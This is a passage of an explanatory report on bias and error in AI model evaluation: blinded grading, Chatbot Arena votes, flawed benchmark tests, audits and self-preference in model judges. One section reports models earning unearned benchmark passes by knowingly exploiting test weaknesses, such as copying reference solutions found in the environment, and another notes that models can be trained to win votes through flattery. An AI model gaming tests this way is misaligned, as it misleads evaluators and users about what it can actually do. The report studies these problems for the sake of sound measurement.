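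*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies and rated the certainty of each conclusion. Comparisons within the same trials gave a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), with moderate certainty. Comparisons between trials gave 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96), with low certainty. The only between-trial estimate adjusted for other trial features was 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22), with very low certainty. It seems to be the MetaBLIND result again, since it is based on the same number of trials.

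The comparisons within trials deserve the most weight because both sets of assessors judge the same outcome in the same patients receiving the same treatment. They suggest that unblinded assessors exaggerate treatment effects, by a modest to large amount. This may not be true of medicine in general, since researchers may use both kinds of assessor because they expect the outcome to be contentious.

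Studies of animals point the same way but are no more conclusive. Hirst, Howick and colleagues (2014) pooled 7,140 comparisons in *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* and found no overall effect of blinded assessment (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). Blinding did reduce the apparent benefit of treatments by 0.06 standard deviations when researchers scored the animals' behaviour, but not when they measured the volume of brain tissue that a stroke had destroyed. This fits the idea that judgement matters, but the effect is very small, and Hirst and colleagues made the comparison only after seeing the main results.

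*Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) found a larger difference in evolutionary biology by matching blinded studies with similar unblinded ones. The unblinded study reported the larger effect in 53 of 83 pairs, and unblinded effects were about 27% larger on average. Holman and colleagues extracted the results without knowing which studies were blinded, but they caution that the two groups may have differed in other ways. The unblinded studies tended to be smaller, and small studies often need a large effect to get published.

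Holman and colleagues also describe an early experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assigned ordinary rats to students, telling some that their rats were bred to be good at mazes and others that theirs were bred to be bad at them. The students who believed they had "clever" rats recorded better performances. They could have misread the results or handled their rats more gently. Someone who only grades existing AI answers can misjudge them but can't affect how they were produced, whereas an engineer who also runs the models can do both.

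Blinding probably matters most where grading needs judgement, but only a few comparisons support this, and MetaBLIND is evidence against it. For the contract summaries, hiding the models' names should have little effect on whether a lawyer finds the termination date in the text, but it could considerably affect whether she thinks the summary is clear enough for a client.

### What an authorship label does to a judgement

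AI researchers have mostly studied the related question of whether people judge a text differently when they believe an AI wrote it. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They chose 30 of the retellings in English translation and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then showed 556 people pairs of passages and asked which passage in each pair better matched the intended style.

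Each participant was randomly assigned to see the passages with no authors' names, with the correct names, or with the names swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared as Queneau's. Because the passages were the same in all three groups, any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the labels.

| Share choosing GPT-4's version | People | 13 language models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
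| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin measure bias as the gap between swapped and correct labels, which was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the language models. The more relevant figure for deciding whether to blind graders is the gap between no labels and correct labels, which was 7.5 points for people and 19.6 for the models. The human judges clearly preferred GPT-4 when the labels were hidden, but with correct labels they slightly preferred Queneau, by a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

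Some of the effect on people may be due to Queneau's reputation, because the correct label included his name as well as identifying the text as human-written. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the test with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they ran that version only on the language models.

The label did not seem to sway the human judges when they had a rule to apply. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt contained it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose GPT-4's version when it was labeled correctly, and only six of 33 did when it was labeled as Queneau's. The numbers are small, but they give no sign that people excused the mistake because of his name. The language models penalized the mistake less when the text was labeled as human-written.

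Other experiments had similar results. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises one in which people preferred AI-written answers when the source was hidden, but liked them less once they knew the source. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a study in which readers favoured news articles labelled as human-written, although the computer-written versions had scored higher for credibility in a blind test.

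Experts might be harder to sway than general readers, and many AI evaluations rely on expert graders. *MedCaseAgent* used expert clinicians but hid the sources from them, so we can't tell from its results how a label would have affected their preferences. Showing the sources to a random half of the clinicians would have tested this with little extra work.

These experiments show that a name can change a grade, but they don't measure developer bias directly. Their participants had no stake in GPT-4, and the label mostly lowered the AI's grades. A company's own staff might favor their employer's model, by much more than 7.5 points or hardly at all. To find out, the company could have staff grade answers from its own model and a rival's, and show the models' names to a randomly chosen half of the staff.

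### Anonymous votes on Chatbot Arena

The best-known blinded comparison of AI models is Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena. A visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models, then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. If a model reveals its identity during the conversation, the operators leave that vote out of the ranking.

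The voters are not employees of the developer, and they judge answers to their own requests. But they have no rubric, and nobody strips the formatting from the answers, so voters can reward features that have little to do with whether an answer is correct.

The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of pairwise contests. Each AI model has a strength, β, and the probability that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths:

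P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

If A wins 60% of its votes against B, excluding ties, the difference in strength is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This is a lead of about 70 points on the leaderboard's scale, which resembles the Elo ratings used in chess.

Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. In August 2024 the operators therefore introduced a correction called style control, which adds a term to the formula so that the chance of winning depends on β_A − β_B + γs. The variable *s* is the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and γ is how strongly those differences sway voters. The operators estimate γ from the votes, which is possible because a model's answers vary in length and formatting from one request to the next, so the data include many contests between the same models with different values of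 *s*.

Suppose that A's answers are usually longer than B's, and that a length difference of this size wins 60% of votes between equally strong models. The correction then removes A's whole 70-point lead, because length alone accounts for it. When the operators first applied the correction, length had by far the largest effect of the features they measured. Some small models with long, heavily formatted answers, such as GPT-4o mini, dropped in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

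Style control can take away credit that a model earned when its answer is longer because it covers something the other answer missed. It also corrects only for the features that the operators count, so flattery, a confident tone and a friendly manner can still win votes. A developer can train its model to use these traits and can find out what works by testing private variants on the site.

Hiding the names doesn't prevent this, because the developer changes the answers and doesn't need to influence the voter. The score still shows which model site visitors preferred, but it is misleading if the developer presents it as evidence that the model reasons better.

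### Recognisable style and shared taste

A company's graders may recognise their own model even after the coordinator has removed its name. Someone who works with a model every day learns its most common words, how it structures explanations and how it apologises. The coordinator could have another program rewrite every answer in one neutral style, but the rewriting might introduce errors or correct them. She could also mix in answers from several other models to make the source harder to identify by elimination. Outside graders are probably the simplest remedy, though many will also have used the popular models.

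Graders who can't tell which model wrote an answer may still share the developer's taste. Companies often write guidelines for their model's answers, for instance that they should be brief and state any uncertainty, and then train the model on ratings from people who follow those guidelines. If the company's staff have come to regard that style as good writing, they will prefer their own model's answers even in a perfectly blind test. Stricter blinding won't change their grades, because the preference is sincere.

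A company could estimate how much bias remains after blinding by giving the same anonymous answers to outside graders. Suppose its staff prefer its model in 62% of pairs when they see the names and 57% when they don't, while outsiders prefer it in 50% without names. Blinding has removed five points of the twelve-point gap between staff and outsiders. The other seven could come from staff recognizing their model's answers or from shared taste, and some may reflect expertise that the outsiders lack.

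## Scoring by fixed code

Even a perfectly blinded grader may prefer the style their company trained its model to use. Scoring by fixed code keeps such preferences out of the individual marks, but any mistake people make in the reference answers or tests affects every answer scored with them.

### What the program compares

The simplest code scorer is an exact-match check, which passes the model's answer only if it is identical, character for character, to a stored reference answer. The benchmark's developers have to decide which differences to ignore. If the reference is "1/2", the check will fail "0.5" unless they allow it. A looser version passes any answer that contains the reference. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that negation can fool this version, since "not Paris" contains "Paris", and so can an answer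 that lists every possibility.

Programming benchmarks mostly use unit tests, which run software on chosen inputs and check the output. SWE-bench, the best-known example, consists of real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report of the fault and the project's code from before the repair, and writes a set of changes to that code, called a patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two groups of tests that decide the result. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second group pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which shows that it broke nothing else. The patch has to pass all the tests, and the model never sees them. The tests came with the original human repair, so they reflect that programmer's idea of what a repair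 should do.

Some scorers run the model's program and a reference program on random inputs and compare the outputs. An incorrect program can pass if the range of inputs is too narrow. For example, the task might be to write a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

A final-state check inspects the computer the model worked on. If the task is to correct a customer's address, the scorer reads the customer's record after the model stops. Whoever writes the check chooses which records it reads and which values it accepts. If it reads only the address, a model that corrects the address but also deletes the customer's orders will pass. If the task allows several good outcomes and the writer thought of only one, a model that reaches another will fail.

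All these programs give the same answer the same mark, whoever submitted it. An operator who wants to be lenient towards one model has to change the program, and other people can compare the two versions. They can also rerun the program on the saved answers, which is much harder with a panel of lawyers. The main exceptions are tests whose results depend on the machine running them. According to OpenAI, some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because of the operating system or the version of Python.

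### How marking errors change a ranking

A false pass is a wrong answer that the program marks correct, and a false fail is a correct answer that it marks wrong. Suppose a model truly solves a share *p* of the tasks. If the program accepts a share *s* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong answers, the observed pass rate *q* is

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The first term counts the correct answers that the program accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers that it lets through.

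| | True rate *p* | Correct answers accepted *s* | Wrong answers accepted *f* | Observed rate *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Model B, same errors as A | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.5175 |
| Model B, more false passes | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.585 |

If the program makes errors at the same rates for both models, A stays ahead as long as the program accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. The gap between their scores is (p_A − p_B)(s − f), so it shrinks from 5 points to 4.25. If the program accepts 5% of A's wrong answers, B moves ahead once the program accepts more than about 14% of B's. False fails can also reverse the order, since with B's error rates unchanged, A falls behind if the program accepts less than about 83% of A's correct answers.

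Differential error, which is larger for some models than for others, distorts a ranking more than error that affects all models equally. A scorer that wrongly fails a tenth of every model's correct answers can still rank the models well, while a more accurate scorer whose errors are concentrated on one model may not.

Shared error matters when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a set of break-in tasks. If the scoring program recognises 70% of successful break-ins and accepts 5% of failed ones, a model that completes 60% of the tasks will score only 44%. The company can then release the model without the safeguards, and it has little reason to check whether the program missed any successes.

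### Correct answers marked wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for false fails in 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agents in these runs operated websites and desktop programs. Two language models judged every run from its screenshots and actions, and two groups of people judged 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

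Of the 150 fail verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of these runs, the agent had completed the task but the program rejected the result. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible.

| Benchmark | What the code checks | Failed runs audited | Correct result rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a virtual computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
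| WebArena | Answer, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, with visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |

One WebArena agent correctly listed the five books the task asked for but still failed. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, one agent ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA.

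The 10.7% is a share of the failed runs, not of all correct answers. If half of all runs passed and every pass was deserved, *s* would be about 0.90, the value in the worked example. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they could not estimate *f*. Sixteen false fails are also too few to show whether the checkers were harder on some agents than on others.

OpenAI found a higher rate of flawed tests in a sample it chose for difficulty. In 2024 it asked software engineers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three experts on each, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In 2026 it audited 138 of the 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

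In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct fix did not need. One test file, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. A model that fixed the bug but gave the function a different name failed before any tests ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three.

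The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably. It is probably far below 59%, since a model is much more likely to keep failing a problem if its test is unfair.

These strict tests can also produce differential error. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced the parameter. A model trained on the project's later history can pass such a test, while an equally capable model without that training will fail. So *s* depends partly on what a developer put into the training data.

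OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

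By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must be passing some broken ones, and these must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete repairs could pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Broken tasks can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it.

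Even common errors in an answer key can leave the ranking of models largely unchanged. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The formula predicts this result if every model that finds the right answer loses credit when the reference answer is wrong.

### Passes without the work

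An agent that does nothing has a true success rate of zero, so its score is *f*. Zhu and colleagues tested such an agent on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. In some of these tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The scorer counts an empty response to such a request as a success. The agent that did nothing passed 38% of all the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35%.

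Submitting empty answers is an easy way to test any code scorer, though a score of zero does not rule out other false passes. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for agents and found scoring flaws in seven. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random inputs missed too many cases. They also cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, which found that weak tests had put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard entries in the wrong position. Neighbouring entries often have similar scores, so small differences in error can reorder them.

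A scorer may also check the wrong evidence. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined 34 simulated tools in four benchmarks and confirmed defects in seven. It also examined MedAgentBench, which asks agents to work with simulated patient records. When an agent tries to change a record, the software always returns a message that the change succeeded but never makes the change, and the scorer counts that message as proof. The designers documented this simplification in their paper, which the agent cannot see. The score shows whether the agent sent a properly worded request. An agent that rereads the record to check its work will find it unchanged and may lose time trying to fix a mistake it did not make.

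The largest differences between models come from runs in which the model bypassed the task. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call a pass unearned if it doesn't reflect a real solution to the intended task. They examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks and counted a violation when they had evidence that the model knowingly exploited a weakness in the test. Most often, the model had obtained the reference solution from material accessible in the test environment. The copied code may be correct, but it still counts as a false pass if *p* stands for what the model can solve by itself.

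Luo and colleagues compared models from the same developer on SWE-bench Pro tasks that the models had passed:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 49 | 24% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 49 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96 | 0% |

These figures don't measure how honest the models are, because access to the internet and to the projects' histories differed between sets of runs, the two companies' models used different harnesses, and a task counted as a violation if any passing attempt at it was a violation. But the scores include the unearned passes, whatever caused them. A reader who compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks would have credited the newer model with dozens of solutions it had not worked out.

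A model can also lose points by behaving better. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and on 12 of those 13 Fable 5 had passed with a violation. On a leaderboard that shows only the pass rate, Fable 5.1 would look like the weaker programmer. (Whether to count such a run as a failure or discard it is a decision about the success rule.)

Language models made these judgements too, and two of the researchers checked them on only 39 runs. They labelled each run as legitimate, unearned or a violation, and agreed on 31. The automated verdicts matched all 31, but the runs they agreed on were probably easier to judge.

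### Passing tests and usable code

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared unit tests with human review of the same code in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged none ready for the project to accept. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, and one did not do its main job. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmer had spent on the whole task.

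Four passing patches is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on both points. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 problems, mixed with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them where any patch came from.

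The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and scaled the models' acceptance rates to match. After this adjustment, the acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

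Not all the rejected patches were false passes. The maintainers rejected some because the code did not work or broke something else, but rejected others for verbose code or a style the project does not allow, which the tests were not meant to check. The models also got one attempt with no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their patches after a review. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of these problems.

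The rejections were not spread evenly across the models. GPT-5's patches were substantially weaker in code quality than those of the Anthropic models. For a buyer who wants code that a project will accept, the unit tests therefore overstate how well GPT-5 compares with the Anthropic models. Nothing suggests that anyone chose the tests to favor GPT-5, since the programmers who wrote them were checking their own fixes.

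METR's maintainers also reviewed a small set of patches that had failed the tests, and they found acceptable patches for only one of 27 problems. That rate isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI had selected problems that o3 kept failing and counted a flawed test even if no model had written a correct patch. With only 27 problems, the true rate in METR's review could also easily be over 10%.

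Human review is also an imperfect standard because it is inconsistent. These maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. A unit test would give each patch the same result every time, but it checks only part of the job, while human review covers nearly all of it.

### Whose errors get repaired

None of these audits was designed to measure whether the errors favour particular developers. Strict tests probably favour developers whose training data included the projects' later history, though OpenAI found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. The highest rates of unearned passes were similar for Anthropic and OpenAI models. The errors clearly differ between models, but there is no good evidence that they favour whoever built or ran the test.

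Developer bias can enter more easily when people decide which errors to look for. OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its own model, o3, had trouble with them. This is a sensible way to find unfair tests, but it can only find tests that were unfair to o3, and it misses any that o3 passed without deserving to.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and its tests wrongly fail each of two models on ten tasks, five of which are the same for both. The developer of one model inspects every task its model failed and repairs the ten faulty tests it finds. Its model's score rises by ten points, but the rival's rises by only five, because the rival's other five wrongful failures are on tasks that the developer's model passed. The developer's model gains five points on its rival even though every repair was correct. The developer could have prevented this by inspecting the rival's failures just as carefully.

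OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro was less one-sided because it also looked for tests that were too weak. The engineers chose weak tests more often than any other fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

A developer can also campaign for a whole benchmark to be dropped, as OpenAI has with SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive, since a benchmark whose answers have leaked can make rivals, particularly open-source models, look better than they are. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, reached a similar verdict. It had once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

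Benchmark makers have reasons to find some errors and not others. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that Scale AI both employs Luo and colleagues and released SWE-bench Pro. The company would gain if readers concluded that the benchmark can be repaired. However, its researchers published a violation rate of 73% on their own company's product, which one would not expect from a biased audit.

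Their repairs also show why the person who makes a fix shouldn't be the only one to test it. In one task, they blocked the route a model had used to reach the protected material. When they replayed the model's steps, the repair seemed to have worked. But in one of seven fresh attempts, a model found another copy elsewhere in the environment. After they removed that copy, no further attempt reached the material, and one model solved the task properly. They tested only three tasks this way.

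### Audits by language models

Checking a benchmark by hand is slow, and human reviewers have approved many faulty tasks. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use language models to compare the four parts of a task: the instructions, the reference solution, the scoring program and the computer setup. They found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed, and the creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the scoring program searched the list for the drugs' ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

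In an audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks, five language models together found 83.3% of the problems that human experts had identified, for less than $15. A benchmark's developers could afford to run such an audit before every release, though Tu and colleagues still want experts to confirm each finding.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major problem, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The share was 14.1% for coding and 42.2% for safety and alignment, where scoring often relies on model judges and rubrics. To check the method, they compared an earlier model's findings on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 with its maintainers' independent repairs. The earlier model had found 14 of the 21 problems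 that the maintainers repaired. About 58% of its findings matched a repair, and some of the others were real problems that the maintainers had missed.

An auditor with that record can help people find tasks to check, but it isn't reliable enough to delete tasks unsupervised. When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The rise doesn't confirm that the flags were right, since removing any tasks that models tend to fail will raise the average. The rankings also changed, so a developer who could choose among several auditing models, or set the threshold for a major problem after seeing the results, could pick the cleaned version that best suits its own model.

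Automated audits may also be worse at finding false passes than false fails. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the agents and the engineers disagreed most about weak tests, which the agents flagged in 4.1% of the benchmark, less than half the engineers' figure. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested their own checking program by planting defects in simulated tools, and it missed most of them. If audits mainly catch unfair failures, corrections will mostly raise scores, and each round of corrections can make a benchmark more lenient.

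An audit could avoid much of this by borrowing from blinded grading. The auditors would sample passes and fails from every model in the same proportions, without knowing which model produced which run, and would decide on the repairs before anyone recalculated the scores. They could then publish each model's estimated *s* and *f* beside its pass rate.

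## Scoring by another model

Fixed code can check whether a contract summary gives the right termination date, but not whether a client would understand the summary. Evaluators increasingly use another language model to judge such questions. The judge model can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon and has no financial stake in the result. But if the company that built the tested model also trained the judge, the company's preferences can still influence the grades without any person acting on them.

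### Three ways to ask for a grade

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. In direct assessment, it reads one answer and gives it a score, such as four out of five. In rubric-based judging, it answers yes or no to each criterion on a list. For the contract summary, the rubric might add points for "states the termination date" and subtract points for "invents an obligation".

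Models that judge answers in pairs are easily swayed by the order of the answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of freely downloadable models compare the same pairs twice, with the order swapped the second time. The judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. Counting these reversals as ties cancels the effect of position, but it also discards any real preference the judge had in those pairs.

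Direct assessment tends to produce scores that are close together. When nine models graded one another in *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), most of the average scores fell between 0.90 and the maximum of 1.00, so a slight bias could change the models' ranking. Rubrics avoid both problems, but they require someone to write the criteria.

All three forms can show self-preference, a judge's tendency to grade its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models. Family preference is the same bias towards related models, such as a smaller model from the same developer.

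A model can favor its own company's answers without anything like loyalty. If it was trained to write in the company's preferred style, it may also favor that style when it grades, much as the company's staff might. A model can also repeat its own mistakes. If it has learned the wrong dose of a drug, it will write that dose in its answer and later mark the answer correct.

Familiar wording may also contribute to judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to the words in its own family's answers as to the words in other families' answers. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity caused the preference.

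A developer can benefit from a judge model that favours its answers even when somebody else runs the test. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in studies that benchmark medical AI. If those judges favour OpenAI's answers, a university group with no stake in the company could publish a result biased towards OpenAI.

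### Separating preference from quality

A judge that gives its own answers the highest scores may be right about them. It may also be lenient towards everyone. To separate these possibilities from self-preference, Spiliopoulou and colleagues had trained human raters score the same answers as the model judges, and fitted a regression:

judge's score = α + δ + β·S + γ·own + λ·family + η + error

S, the average score from three human raters, stands for the answer's real quality. The slope β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and δ measures how lenient the judge is. α is a common starting level, and η allows for differences between the qualities being graded, such as completeness and conciseness. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, while "family" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote it. So γ measures self-preference and λ measures family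 preference.

Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge will score its own answer at 0.65 and the other model's at 0.40. A reader without the human scores could not tell from the 0.25 gap whether the judge's answer was better.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this to 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 requests. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, but two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly for faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were small, but the self-preference was about as large as the 0.02 gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

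The method depends on the human scores. If the raters miss a real advantage in a model's answers and the judge's scores reflect it, the regression will count the difference as self-preference. The raters all agreed in 81% of cases, but mostly because high scores were common; agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. The main results still held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated models.

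Awuni and colleagues controlled for quality by comparing the scores that different judges gave the same candidate. No judge scored its own answers, so any favouritism had to be towards a related model.

| Family of the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
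| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

When different judges' scores for the same candidate were compared, all four judges favoured models from their own family, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Looking only at a judge's own verdicts can hide or exaggerate this bias. Yi's judge looks neutral because it gave Yi's answers about half of its support, but the other judges gave them much less. Qwen's judge looks heavily biased, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest.

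That average did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for blind human judgements of quality. However, their two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so they may have missed smaller differences in quality.

### Preference on checkable criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether self-preference persists when each criterion has a definite answer. Twelve models graded their own and each other's outputs on two benchmarks where code can determine whether each criterion is met. IFEval consists of requests with instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems with unit tests. For LiveCodeBench, the judge read a program and predicted whether it would pass each test.

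One measure of self-preference divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failed outputs by the average rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20.

GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed programs, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failed programs. The ratio between these rates is so large partly because GPT-5 almost never passed unrelated models' failures. The difference affects few verdicts because GPT-5's own programs seldom failed. GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

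| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 as judge | Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that its own programs failed | 5.8% | 36.3% |
| Own failures it wrongly passed | 38.0% | 77.8% |
| Unrelated models' failures it wrongly passed | 1.9% | 57.9% |
| Ratio of the two false pass rates | 20 | 1.3 |
| Points added to its own score | about 2 | about 7 |

The last row is the failure rate multiplied by the gap between the two false pass rates. Llama 4 Maverick, with a ratio of only 1.3, would have inflated its own score more than three times as much as GPT-5 would have inflated its own. For a leaderboard, the added points matter more than the ratio.

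Some of GPT-5's gap may come from its programming skill rather than self-preference. A strong programmer's failures tend to be subtler than a weak one's, so any judge would miss more of GPT-5's. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with single models of similar ability, using only the tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 12.8) and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B (6.5 to 39.0).

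Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat each verdict as independent. The failures come from at most 177 programs, with about 32 tests each, so a judge that misreads one faulty program can mark many of its failed tests as passed.

The evidence from IFEval is much weaker. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly distinguishable from 1. GPT-5 failed only 32 instructions and wrongly passed seven of them. The strongest results on checkable criteria therefore come from a task where running the code could settle the question, but the judge had to decide by reading it.

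Pombal and colleagues also compared the three forms of judging on IFEval, but left out GPT-5 and the Claude models because of the cost. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in the other two forms, where it was about equal. They suggest that a judge may recognise its own answer more easily when it is shown next to another model's.

HealthBench tests medical conversations with 48,562 criteria, many of them matters of opinion. Code can't check these, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large models as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 more points out of 100 than its general leniency would explain. The largest shift, nearly 11 points, came from Gemma 3 4B, a very small model that few people would choose as a judge.

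GPT-5 already led the next model by about eight points on the reference scores, so the extra points it gave itself only exaggerated its lead. Gemma 3 4B ranked tenth of the twelve models, and 11 extra points would have tied it with the fourth-place model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5 extra points, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none.

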